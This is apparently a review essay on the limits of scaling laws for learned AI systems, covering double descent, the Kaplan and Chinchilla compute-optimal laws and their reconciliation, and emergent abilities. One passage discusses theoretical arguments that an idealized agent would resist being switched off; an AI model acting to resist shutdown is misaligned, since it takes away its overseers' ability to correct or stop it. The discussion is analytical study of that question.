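# Where scaling and safety theories of learned AI systems stop applying

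## What it means for a theory of learned systems to stop applying

A learned AI system is a computer program whose behavior comes mostly from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Some theories about these systems predict how fast errors fall as a system grows, and others predict what a system will do once it outperforms the people who supervise it. Each theory is supported only for a limited range of system sizes, data and task difficulty, called its regime. People also use theories outside their regimes, often with good reason, because the system they want to know about does not exist yet.

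Researchers have now tested eight predictions of this sort near or past the edge of their regime. Four are about performance: how language-model error falls with size, whether abilities appear suddenly, whether reasoning collapses on long tasks, and whether accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on unfamiliar data. The other four are about safety: what happens when training optimizes a learned reward too strongly, what a weak supervisor can teach a stronger model, whether more capable models fail more coherently, and whether safety training carries over to situations it did not cover.

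### Training, loss and distributions

Most current systems are neural networks, which are long formulas with up to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs the network on some examples, computes a penalty for the errors, slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this many times. The average penalty is called the loss. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 1/2, and about 4.6 if it was 1/100.

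*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning system as consisting of an architecture (the form of the formula), data, a task, and a learning rule. An experimenter can inspect all of these and record every parameter at every step. Developing a theory is difficult because the components interact in complicated ways.

Training data are a sample from a population called the training distribution. New examples from the same population are in-distribution, and examples from a different one are out-of-distribution, or OOD. For a model trained on one hospital's scans, a scan of that hospital's next patient is in-distribution, but scans from a second hospital with a different scanner are probably OOD. Standard learning theory assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao,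 2026) describes this assumption as a contract that deployment often breaks.

No algorithm can prevent every failure of this kind. If the second hospital treats a kind of patient that the first never sees, the first hospital's data could be consistent with either of two opposite diagnoses for those patients. A learner with only that data can't tell which case it is in, so it must go wrong in at least one of them. Any prediction about unfamiliar data therefore needs an assumption about what stays the same.

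A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to measurements at several sizes. A basic version is

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the amount of model size, data or computing power, L∞ is a floor that no amount of C can get below, and the fit supplies L∞, A and α. If α were 0.05, a tenfold increase in C would remove about 11% of the loss above the floor. On logarithmic axes, the loss above the floor makes a straight line, and it is very tempting to lay a ruler along it and keep drawing. Using a theory or fitted curve beyond the range in which anyone tested it is extrapolation.

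### How theorems, fitted formulas and idealized agents fail

"The theory failed" means something different for a theorem, for a formula fitted to experiments, and for an argument about an idealized agent.

A theorem gives no guarantee outside its stated assumptions, so no experiment there can refute it, though an experiment can refute a claim that the theorem accounts for a particular system. A theorem can also become useless while its assumptions hold. Classical theory measures the flexibility of a class of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of data points to which the class can attach every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. For simple networks with p parameters, this number is at most of the order of p log p, and the resulting bound on test error is informative only when there are at least about as many examples as parameters. Many working networks have far more parameters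 than examples. Zhao notes that the bound still holds for these networks but is too loose to be useful.

A fitted formula is supported only by the runs it was fitted to, and it can be wrong outside their range. The floor L∞ is a common source of error, because a small mistake in estimating it distorts the exponent α. Zhao treats a scaling law as a local empirical model that can hold across several orders of magnitude and then fail when a new bottleneck appears, such as a shortage of good data.

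Arguments about idealized agents begin with a simplified decision-maker, such as one that always takes the action with the highest expected score on a single fixed goal. A theorist may deduce from this premise that the agent would resist being switched off, because an agent that is off scores nothing. The argument stops applying when the premise does not describe the system. If a trained network has no single fixed goal, we can learn little about it from even a flawless deduction. Seeing a language model resist shutdown would not confirm the premise either, since the model might do so because its training text contains many stories in which machines resist. These arguments are the hardest to test because they seldom make numerical predictions.

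In established sciences, theories come with stated limits. Physics teachers, for example, present Hooke's law for springs together with the stretch beyond which a spring stays deformed. Simon and colleagues want the same of a mature theory of deep learning. One of their seven requirements is that it be "humble", meaning solid in what it describes and explicit about what it cannot describe. They discuss the theory of very wide networks whose parameters barely move during training. Its mathematics is exact, but real networks reorganize their internal features as they learn, and the theory often overestimates how much data they need. Simon and colleagues also expect their own theory to break down in many small, hand-built cases, so researchers who test ideas on toy systems may be working outside the regime where the theory applies.

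### Genuine limits and artifacts

When a prediction and an observation disagree, there are three possible verdicts.

- A genuine limit: an assumption of the theory is false in the new regime, and better measurement would not repair the prediction.
- A setup artifact: the result comes from the formula, toy system or stand-in that researchers used to derive or test the theory.
- A measurement artifact: the result comes from the metric, the test items, the cap on output length, or the sample.

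One disagreement can be a mixture of these. Agreement needs checking too, because an apparent success can also be an artifact. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognize the mark that one hospital prints on the scans of its sickest patients. It will do well on every test from that hospital because the test scans share the training data's flaw.

Seven checks help to tell the verdicts apart.

1. Predict before measuring. With a scaling law, this means fitting the small runs, writing down a forecast, and only then looking at a larger run. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, illustrate the danger of the opposite order with a parody: they "explain" two puzzling error curves by the number of prime numbers among a network's rounded parameters. The count tracks the curves nicely. It is also worthless, since they found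 it after the fact.
2. Inspect the pattern of the errors. Scatter on both sides of a fitted curve is probably noise. If the largest runs all miss on the same side, the formula lacks something.
3. Change the metric. A pass-or-fail score can jump while the underlying loss falls smoothly.
4. Change how quantities are counted. "Size" and "complexity" have several reasonable definitions, and a surprising curve may belong to only one of them.
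5. Lift the output or sample budget. A model that solves a problem in 1% of independent attempts will look incapable in a test that allows one attempt. Given a hundred, it has a 63% chance of at least one success.
6. Test the assumption directly. According to *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), measurements of test error cannot settle whether larger networks become more sensitive to their training sample, because test error can fall while the sensitivity still rises. One has to measure the sensitivity itself.
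7. Intervene on the suspected cause. If a feature of the setup produces the effect, then moving that feature should move the effect.

None of these is conclusive alone, because someone who tries enough metrics or definitions of size will eventually find one that makes an anomaly disappear.

### Double descent

The history of one error curve illustrates the checks. Statistics textbooks long taught that a model that is too simple misses real patterns (high bias), while one that is too flexible fits the accidents of its particular sample (high variance). Test error plotted against flexibility should therefore form a U, and the practical advice was to stop near the bottom. Large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data, although by this reasoning they should do badly.

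*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) proposed extending the U-shaped curve of test error. In one experiment, the models were trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Each model was a sum of N random wave-shaped functions, and training adjusted only the weight on each wave. As N grew, test error first fell and then rose, tracing the U. It peaked at N = 10,000, where the model had just enough adjustable weights to fit every training image and was useless as a classifier. Beyond that point, called the interpolation threshold, error fell a second time, which gives double descent its name, and ended below the bottom of the U.

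Their explanation is based on which perfect fit the procedure selects. At the threshold, essentially only one curve passes through every point, and it has to swing wildly to do so. Past the threshold, there are infinitely many perfect fits, and the procedure selects the one with the smallest weights. Increasing N makes fits with even smaller weights available. In a demonstration with ten data points, increasing the number of random functions from 40 to 4,000 reduced the size of the weights from about 695 to about 159 and made the fitted curve visibly smoother.

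Belkin and colleagues reported the same shape for two-layer neural networks, decision trees and other methods, and presented it as a limit of the classical analysis. In *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar reexamined the methods other than neural networks and looked at what the horizontal axis measured. A decision tree sorts examples into groups called leaves. In the tree experiment, Belkin and colleagues first increased the number of leaves in a single tree. When the tree ran out of useful leaves, they added more trees and averaged their predictions. The horizontal axis therefore combined two different operations, adding leaves and adding trees, into one growing number.

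Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. With the number of trees fixed, error either followed the usual U-shaped curve or fell and then flattened as leaves were added. With the number of leaves fixed, adding trees only reduced error. When they changed the point at which they switched from adding leaves to adding trees, the peak in error moved with the switch or disappeared. *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning* (2025) later tested tree-based models on a genomic prediction task and likewise found double descent only when complexity grew along both axes together.

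The switch is harder to see in linear regression, which includes the random-wave model. Up to the threshold, every new function adds a weight to fit. Curth and colleagues proved that beyond the threshold, the smallest-weights solution is equivalent to fitting a fixed number of weights, one per training example, to inputs built from a growing set of functions. By controlling when the switch happened, they could move the peak or produce several peaks, even in models that never fit their training data perfectly.

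They also replaced the parameter count with an effective count. All these methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels. To get the effective count, they summed the squared weights for each test input, averaged those sums over the test inputs, and multiplied by the number of training examples, n. For a method that averages the k nearest examples, the effective count is n/k, so the method counts as most complex when it copies the label of a single neighbor. When they plotted the double-descent curves against the effective count, the curves became U-shaped.

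The replotting is the weaker half of the case. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that the effective count is tied so closely to test error that it rules out a second descent by construction. When they instead measure complexity by how independently a model can treat two different inputs, the second descent remains for random waves and for forests of trees. The dispute is over whether averaging more trees makes a model more complex, not over the error curves. The objection does not affect the moving peak, which does not depend on the effective count.

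For trees and boosting (a method that adds small trees in sequence), the peak is thus an artifact of the setup, which used the raw parameter count as a faulty proxy for model complexity. The errors were real and correctly measured. The practical advice against perfect fits still fails, since some models past the threshold did beat the best classical ones. In linear regression, the peak is proven. Zhao sets out the theorem for uncorrelated features in the limit of large samples. With signal and noise both of strength 1, the error above the unavoidable noise is 1 when there are half as many features as examples, 9 at nine-tenths as many, infinite when the numbers are equal, and 1.5 at twice as many. The theorem shows that variance can rise and then fall, which is consistent with the split of error into bias and variance.

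Neural networks, the case that started the discussion, remain unsettled. Curth and colleagues deliberately left them out. Allerbo and Schön noticed that Belkin and colleagues had started each small network from the trained weights of the next smaller one but started the large networks at random. On the digit images, the second descent began exactly where the starting method changed, which looks like another hidden switch. But Belkin and colleagues also found double descent, with noisier results, when they used random starts throughout, and Allerbo and Schön found it on a second image collection with uniform random starts. It disappeared under Allerbo and Schön's complexity measure, because the larger networks were less complex by that measure. The peak also appears as training time or the amount of data grows, according to earlier work summarized in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal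 Compression* (2026), and it is not obvious what the second axis would be in those cases.

Extrapolating the double descent curve to large language models would mostly have given wrong predictions, whichever side is right about the curve's cause. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of these models. They suggest that this is because ordinary training includes measures against overfitting, such as stopping early, which flatten the peak.

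## Language-model loss: two scaling laws that disagreed

Scaling studies of large language models began with the question of how to divide a limited amount of computation between a larger model and more text. Developers usually know in advance how much computation a training run can use. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, because each token requires roughly two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If the total, C, is fixed, doubling the size of the model means halving the amount of text.

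Two studies fitted power laws for how to divide training compute, C, between model size and amount of text, and their results conflicted. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that both should grow as roughly C^0.50.

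The gap matters because it grows with compute. Under the 2020 law, 100 times the compute should go to a model about 29 times larger, trained on 3.5 times as much text. Under the 2022 law, the model and the amount of text should each be ten times larger. With 10,000 times the compute, the recommended model is about 830 times larger under the 2020 law and 100 times larger under the 2022 law.

Developers first followed the 2020 law, tripling the size of their models without training them on more text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens.

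### A forecast and its test

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell along nearly straight lines on logarithmic axes, and doubling the parameter count cut it by about 5%. They suggested that "big models may be more important than big data."

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the exponent in three ways. When they took the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute, the best model size grew as C^0.50. When they trained many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and found the size with the lowest loss for each budget, the exponent was 0.49. When they fitted a formula for the loss itself, it was 0.46.

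They then predicted that the best model size for a much larger run, with Gopher's training budget, was between 40 and 70 billion parameters, at most a quarter of Gopher's size. They trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens and named it Chinchilla, which is also the usual name of the 2022 law. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of the exam questions in MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It did worse than Gopher on only four of 62 varied tasks from BIG-bench.

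This is good evidence that Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. It is weaker evidence that the exponent is exactly 0.50, because the comparison had only one pair of models at that scale, and the two also differed slightly in optimizer, tokenizer and mix of training text.

### The Chinchilla formula

The third estimate came from this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

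E is the loss that even a predictor that knew the true probability of every next token would incur, because people's writing is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, no matter how long the model trains. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens, for a limited number of steps.

Replacing D with C/(6N) and minimizing L over N gives the best split. At the minimum, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). When α and β are nearly equal, the exponent is close to one half, and the best number of tokens per parameter stays nearly constant as budgets grow.

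The constants in the original publication were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication by the research group Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error. The original publication already contained signs of the problem. Its uncertainty range for the size exponent ran only from 0.454 to 0.455, which would have required about 600,000 training runs. Its constants also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20.

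The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. They give an exponent of 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

L = 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97

For Gopher, the same constants give 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132, or about 2.00. Gopher's size term is smaller, but its data term is much larger. The difference of 0.03 looks small compared with the gap in exam scores, and how loss translates into abilities is a separate problem.

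### Why the exponents differed

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced most of the disagreement to how the 2020 study counted parameters. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of N because the results for models of different depths then fell on a single line. This hardly matters in a large model, but many of their models were small, and in a small model the embeddings can make up most of the parameters.

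The reconciliation has four steps.

1. Relate the two ways of counting. If models keep the same proportions as they grow, the number of embedding parameters rises with the width of the network and the number of other parameters with the cube of the width. Using the sizes of the Chinchilla models, Pearce and Song estimated that total parameters equal N + 47,491·N^(1/3), where N excludes embeddings. At N = 1.5 billion, embeddings make up less than 4% of the total. At about 10 million they make up half. At 768, the smallest size in the 2020 study, the formula implies more than 400,000 embedding parameters.
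2. Put this relation into the Chinchilla formula, so that it predicts loss from non-embedding parameters and non-embedding compute.
3. Solve for the best N at each budget. The answer is no longer a power law. On logarithmic axes its slope is about 0.76 for the tiniest models, rises for a while, and then falls toward 0.51 as the embeddings become negligible.
4. Simulate the 2020 study. Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves for 20 models between 790 and 1.58 billion parameters and fitted a straight line to the best ones. The slope was 0.78 with the corrected constants and 0.74 with the original ones.

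Even if the Chinchilla formula were exactly true, someone who measured small models using the 2020 method would have reported an exponent close to 0.73. The true curve bends, but so slightly over the measured range that it looks like a straight line.

Pearce and Song also checked this on real models, but only five tiny ones with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. For the same training runs, the exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Changing how they set the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) moved the exponent only between 0.46 and 0.58.

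The same method explains much of a second mismatch, in how fast loss falls with compute C. In the 2020 study, which used a formula with no floor, loss fell as C^(−0.057). With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.178). When Pearce and Song fitted a curve without a floor to their simulated small models, they got C^(−0.069), close to the 2020 result.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) investigated the disagreement experimentally in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the 2020 result with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then changed one part of the setup after another, using over 900 training runs on two collections of web text.

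| Setup | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 study | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Also count the last layer's computation | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each budget | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune settings for each model size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Ignoring it understated the computation by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.

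Warmup is an initial period in which the learning rate rises from near zero. The 2020 study used a fixed warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, and many small models would ideally have finished training before it ended. Because these models needed extra text to complete the warmup, small budgets appeared to favor smaller models trained on more text, and the best model size appeared to grow too steeply with budget. The batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes between adjustments, caused a similar problem. At half a million tokens per batch, the small models received only a few hundred adjustments.

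Hoffmann and colleagues had instead argued that the two laws disagreed because the 2020 study did not match its learning-rate schedule to each run's length. In the table, however, correcting the schedule moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, while tuning the other settings without any learning-rate decay brought it to about 0.50. Pearce and Song also found that the schedule barely mattered.

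The two reconciliations give parameter counting different weight. In the experiments of Porian and colleagues, counting the last layer accounts for 0.13 to 0.17 of a total drop of about 0.34 in the exponent, while in Pearce and Song's simulation counting explains nearly all of the drop. The results differ partly because they start from different exponents. The raw exponent in the 2020 study was 0.88, and Kaplan and colleagues reached the famous 0.73 by applying a mathematical correction for the fixed batch size. Porian and colleagues explain the drop from 0.88, so batch size is among their causes, whereas Pearce and Song start from 0.73, which already allows for batch size. Only Porian and colleagues identify the warmup problem, which a purely analytical account could not have found.

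On either account, the 0.73 exponent was a result of the experimental setup. The loss measurements were sound, but the exponent described small models under a particular way of training them and counting their parameters.

Two results in the 2020 paper already conflicted. From their measurements of overfitting, Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the amount of text should grow as C^0.54, but under their recommended split it grew only as about C^0.26. They noticed the conflict and calculated that at about 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, give or take a factor of ten, the predicted loss would drop below what that much text could support, so the laws had to fail at or before that point. They speculated that this might be where a model has extracted all the reliable information in language. It now seems more likely that the recommended split gave the models too little text. If text had grown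 as C^0.50, the limit set by the data would have fallen nearly as fast as the predicted loss.

### The interaction that the additive formula leaves out

The 2022 Chinchilla law may still overestimate the best size for large models. Hoffmann and colleagues gave this warning because their line for the best model size bent slightly downward at their largest compute budgets. Developers also deliberately depart from the law's recommended split between model size and training data, partly because a smaller model costs less to run. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that OLMo-7B was trained on 17.5 times as many tokens as the law recommends for its size, and Llama 3 70B on more than ten times as many. Errors in the formula far from the recommended split therefore matter in practice.

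The formula makes a strong assumption there. Since the term A/N^α does not contain D, growing a model from one to two billion parameters always lowers the predicted loss by about 0.077, whether the training text contains ten billion tokens or ten trillion. In the language of calculus, the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D is zero. This is true of any formula that adds a function of N to a function of D. The 2020 formula for loss under limited data was different:

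L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

Here N_c and D_c are fitted constants, and the outer exponent makes the benefit of extra parameters depend on the amount of text.

In *Skaling*, a study from Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption on 404 public training runs known as Farseer, which cover models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and training sets of 1 to 512 billion tokens. For each run, they fitted a small curved surface to the neighboring runs and computed the mixed derivative from it, without assuming any overall formula. The derivative was nonzero across the whole grid and mostly negative, which means that extra parameters generally lower the loss more when there is more text to train on.

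The effect is easy to overlook because the Chinchilla formula, fitted to these runs, explains 99.5% of the variation in loss within the range of the data. But the remaining errors have a pattern that random noise would not produce. They form a saddle, too high toward one pair of opposite corners of the grid and too low toward the other pair, and they reach several percent where model size and the amount of text are most out of balance.

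Videau and colleagues add one number, k, to the formula:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. On Farseer and on SK-Grid, a second set of runs trained by Meta, the fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45. The new formula was tested by fitting it to part of each grid and predicting the losses of larger runs. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the measured loss.

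| Runs to predict | Chinchilla formula | Skaling formula |
|---|---|---|
| Farseer, larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 |
| Farseer, more text | 1.98 | 0.88 |
| Farseer, far beyond the grid in both (7 runs) | 2.46 | 2.31 |
| SK-Grid, larger models | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| SK-Grid, more text | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| SK-Grid, far beyond the grid in both (3 runs) | 5.17 | 0.70 |

The new formula is better on both datasets for modest extrapolation. The evidence is limited for far extrapolation, which a developer planning an expensive run needs most. On SK-Grid, the gain is large but rests on three runs. On Farseer, the gain is only 0.15 percentage points, less than the variation between repeated fits, and a more complicated formula with nine fitted numbers scored 2.43. All three formulas are about equally wrong far outside the Farseer grid.

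The original Chinchilla runs give even less reason to switch, since their fitted k is 0.77, closer to the additive case. The error for longer training falls from 0.63% to 0.51%, while the error for larger models rises slightly, from 1.16% to 1.28%. Videau and colleagues caution that training settings can strengthen or weaken the apparent interaction, and that this may partly explain why the datasets differ. The additive assumption is false for Farseer and SK-Grid as they were trained, and a better program for fitting the law would not change that. It is unclear how much of the interaction is common to language models in general and how much comes from the training settings.

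The choice of formula can matter a great deal for planning. Extrapolated to 2×10^25 operations on Farseer, the Chinchilla formula puts the best ratio at about 380 tokens per parameter, while the Skaling formula puts it at 20 to 40. Two estimates that use only the measured slopes of the loss also give 20 to 40. These results don't provide a new rule of thumb, because the fitted exponents imply that the best ratio should rise with compute on SK-Grid but fall on Farseer.

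The refit also casts doubt on reading E as the true unpredictability of language, because the estimate depends heavily on the chosen formula. On the same Farseer runs, the estimated floor is 0.45 under the Chinchilla formula and 0.03 under the Skaling formula. None of the runs came close enough to the floor to show where it is, so a lower floor with a slower decline fits about as well as a higher floor with a faster one. Videau and colleagues do not conclude from the lower estimate that text is almost perfectly predictable.

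### Formulas with a built-in breakdown

Sometimes the algebra of a fitted law shows that it must fail somewhere. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, studied what happens when developers take a trained model and train it further. In some of their more than 450 runs, the second stage used computer code or mathematics. In others, they enlarged the model, for instance by duplicating its layers, and continued on the original kind of text. With D₁ tokens in the first stage and D₂ in the second, the loss followed

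L = A·D₁^(−α₁)·D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

A longer first stage gives the second stage a better start, but it also shrinks the exponent on D₂, so each further token helps less. In one comparison, a model grown from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters was ahead at first, but a model trained from scratch eventually overtook it.

Taken literally, the formula implies that once log D₁ exceeds α₂/α₃, the exponent changes sign and further training raises the loss without limit. With the fitted values, this would happen at around 10^17 tokens, several thousand times the 15 trillion reported for Llama 3. Liew and Kato expect the formula to fail well before then, and suggest a repair in which D₁ levels off at some maximum effective value.

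A less remote prediction is that the loss curves of starting models trained for different lengths will cross, after which the model with the shorter first stage does better. Liew and Kato looked for the crossing by enlarging a 15-million-parameter model and training it on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter. They found none, but by then random variation between runs was as large as the differences they were looking for. A larger model showed no crossing either. Diminishing returns are well supported within the tested range, but the reversal has only been derived algebraically, not observed.

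Another approach is to write changes of slope into the formula from the start. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, build theirs from power laws joined by smooth bends, which they call breaks. With one input x and one break, the basic component is

y = b·x^(−c₀)·[1 + (x^c₁/d)^(1/f)]^(−f)

If f is positive, y falls with exponent c₀ when x^c₁ is much smaller than d, because the bracket is then close to 1, and with exponent c₀ + c₁ when x^c₁ is much larger than d. The constant f determines how sharp the bend is. The full formula combines many such components and takes any number of inputs, including parameters, data, training steps and learning rate. It also has terms that can push the error back up, which a plain sum of falling power laws cannot do. It includes them because too high a learning rate or too many passes over a small dataset can make a model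 worse.

Caballero and colleagues report that their formula extrapolates considerably more accurately than earlier ones across varied tasks and architectures. But a break well beyond the largest run leaves almost no trace in the smaller ones, so a formula that can describe the break afterward may still not have predicted it. Fitting more numbers does not guarantee better forecasts either. In most of Videau and colleagues' comparisons, the nine-number formula did worse than the six-number one, although they acknowledge that it may simply be harder to fit.

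### Are the exponents universal?

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, take nearly the opposite position. They argue that for current language models the exponents are always the same, and that changes in data or design alter only the coefficients in front. Physicists use the word "universality" for this kind of situation, in which very different materials share the same exponents. Their formula is

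L = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

where m is the width of the network, ℓ is the number of layers, and L₀ is the floor.

Each exponent has a proposed mechanism. The one-third comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. As the predictions approach near-certainty, the signal that drives learning fades, and the loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time. The width term arises because a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with each other. This interference shrinks as 1/m. The depth term arises because many layers make similar small corrections, so their errors average out as 1/ℓ.

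A model of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. For the best-shaped model of a given size, the width and depth terms combine into a single term that falls as N^(−1/3). Text and parameters should therefore grow in equal proportion, as in the Chinchilla law, and the loss above the floor should fall with training compute C as C^(−1/6).

The Chinchilla data fit this well. The corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, are both near one third, and the compute exponent of 0.178 is near one sixth. Liu and Gore also get good fits with fixed exponents on Farseer and on the Pythia family of public models. They left out some runs with too little training text because the formula is meant only for large, well-trained models.

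Farseer is also where Videau and colleagues found the interaction between model size and amount of text. In their fitted formula, with unlimited text, the loss above the floor falls roughly as N^(−0.13) on Farseer and N^(−0.23) on SK-Grid, not as N^(−1/3). Liu and Gore regard interactions as small corrections that matter less in larger, better-trained models, so both accounts could describe the same grid tolerably well. It is hard to choose between them because the floor is undetermined. For now, universality is a hypothesis with a plausible mechanism, and Liu and Gore say it needs more verification.

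### When fresh text runs out

Every run behind the Chinchilla law used less than one full pass through its text, so D in the formula means tokens that the model has never seen. The supply of such tokens is finite, and Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with one trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 216 trillion. A developer who runs out of new text has to repeat some, and the law was not fitted to runs that repeat text.

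A 2023 formula by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, which Caballero and colleagues use as a baseline, extends the law by discounting repetition. It replaces D with an effective amount of data,

U + U·d·(1 − e^(−R/d))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and d is a fitted constant. If d were 10, ten extra passes would be worth about 6.3 passes over fresh text, and no amount of repetition would be worth more than ten. The formula never predicts that repetition does harm. Caballero and colleagues include a separate overfitting term so that the loss can turn upward after too many passes.

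Liu and Gore doubt that unique text is the fundamental limit. They attribute the fall in loss to the number of well-chosen training steps, so once a dataset is large and varied enough, further gains could come from taking more steps over the same text. The Chinchilla and Farseer fits cannot settle this, because in one-pass training every new step also brings new text. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to hold the text fixed and keep training. The loss should keep falling with the cube root of training time through many repetitions if Liu and Gore are right, but level off if the discounting formula is right.

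## Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A developer who can forecast a model's loss still has to work out what a model with that loss can do. The simplest expectation is that, because loss falls smoothly as models grow, scores on arithmetic or exams should rise smoothly too, and developers should be able to use small models to predict what large ones will do.

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported tasks on which this expectation failed. Small models scored near chance, and models above a certain size did clearly better. Wei and colleagues called these abilities emergent, meaning that larger models have them and smaller ones don't. If abilities appear this way, nobody can forecast them by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. This would include dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers.

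A model's loss can fall smoothly even when one of its abilities jumps, because loss is an average over every token in a large and varied collection of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the loss on those tokens suddenly drops from 3 to 0.5. The average falls by 0.00025, which is too small to notice on a plot. Inferring smooth abilities from smooth loss therefore requires assuming that rare tokens improve as steadily as the rest.

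### How an all-or-nothing score can create a jump

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected in 2023 that the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is k tokens long and the test gives credit only if all of them are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, given that the earlier ones are right, it gets the whole answer right with probability

p × p × … × p = p^k

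For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 34.9% |

The model improves steadily from row to row, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Raising p by one percentage point adds about 0.02 points to the score when p is 0.5 and about four points when p is 0.9. A short test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, a model in the top row would score exactly zero about nine times out of ten, so the test would usually fail to detect its ability. Mixing easy and hard questions makes the rise somewhat more gradual, because p reaches high values at different times for different questions.

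If this were the whole explanation, a graded score would make every jump disappear. Developers could then forecast an ability by extrapolating p from small models and raising it to the power k. The forecast would still be sensitive to small errors in p, since changing the predicted p from 0.89 to 0.91 raises the expected score from 31% to 39%.

Multiple-choice questions have a different kind of threshold, because the model gets no credit until the right option becomes its most probable one, and full credit after that. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored four multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared. But *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schaeffer's group also found that 8% of the BIG-bench datasets with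 the sharpest breakthroughs remained emergent.

### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

Another weakness of the 2022 reports was their emphasis on model size. LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion parameters, outscores the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the MMLU exam questions because its developers trained it on more text and filtered it better. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, therefore plotted scores against pretraining loss, the loss on the general text that a model learns from first. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, using the same tokenizer and nearly the same design. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on twelve datasets.

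Models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of size. On eight of the datasets, scores rose from the beginning as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam collection called C-Eval, and math word problems in English and in Chinese), scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. The threshold was nearly the same for all four, despite differences in language and answer format.

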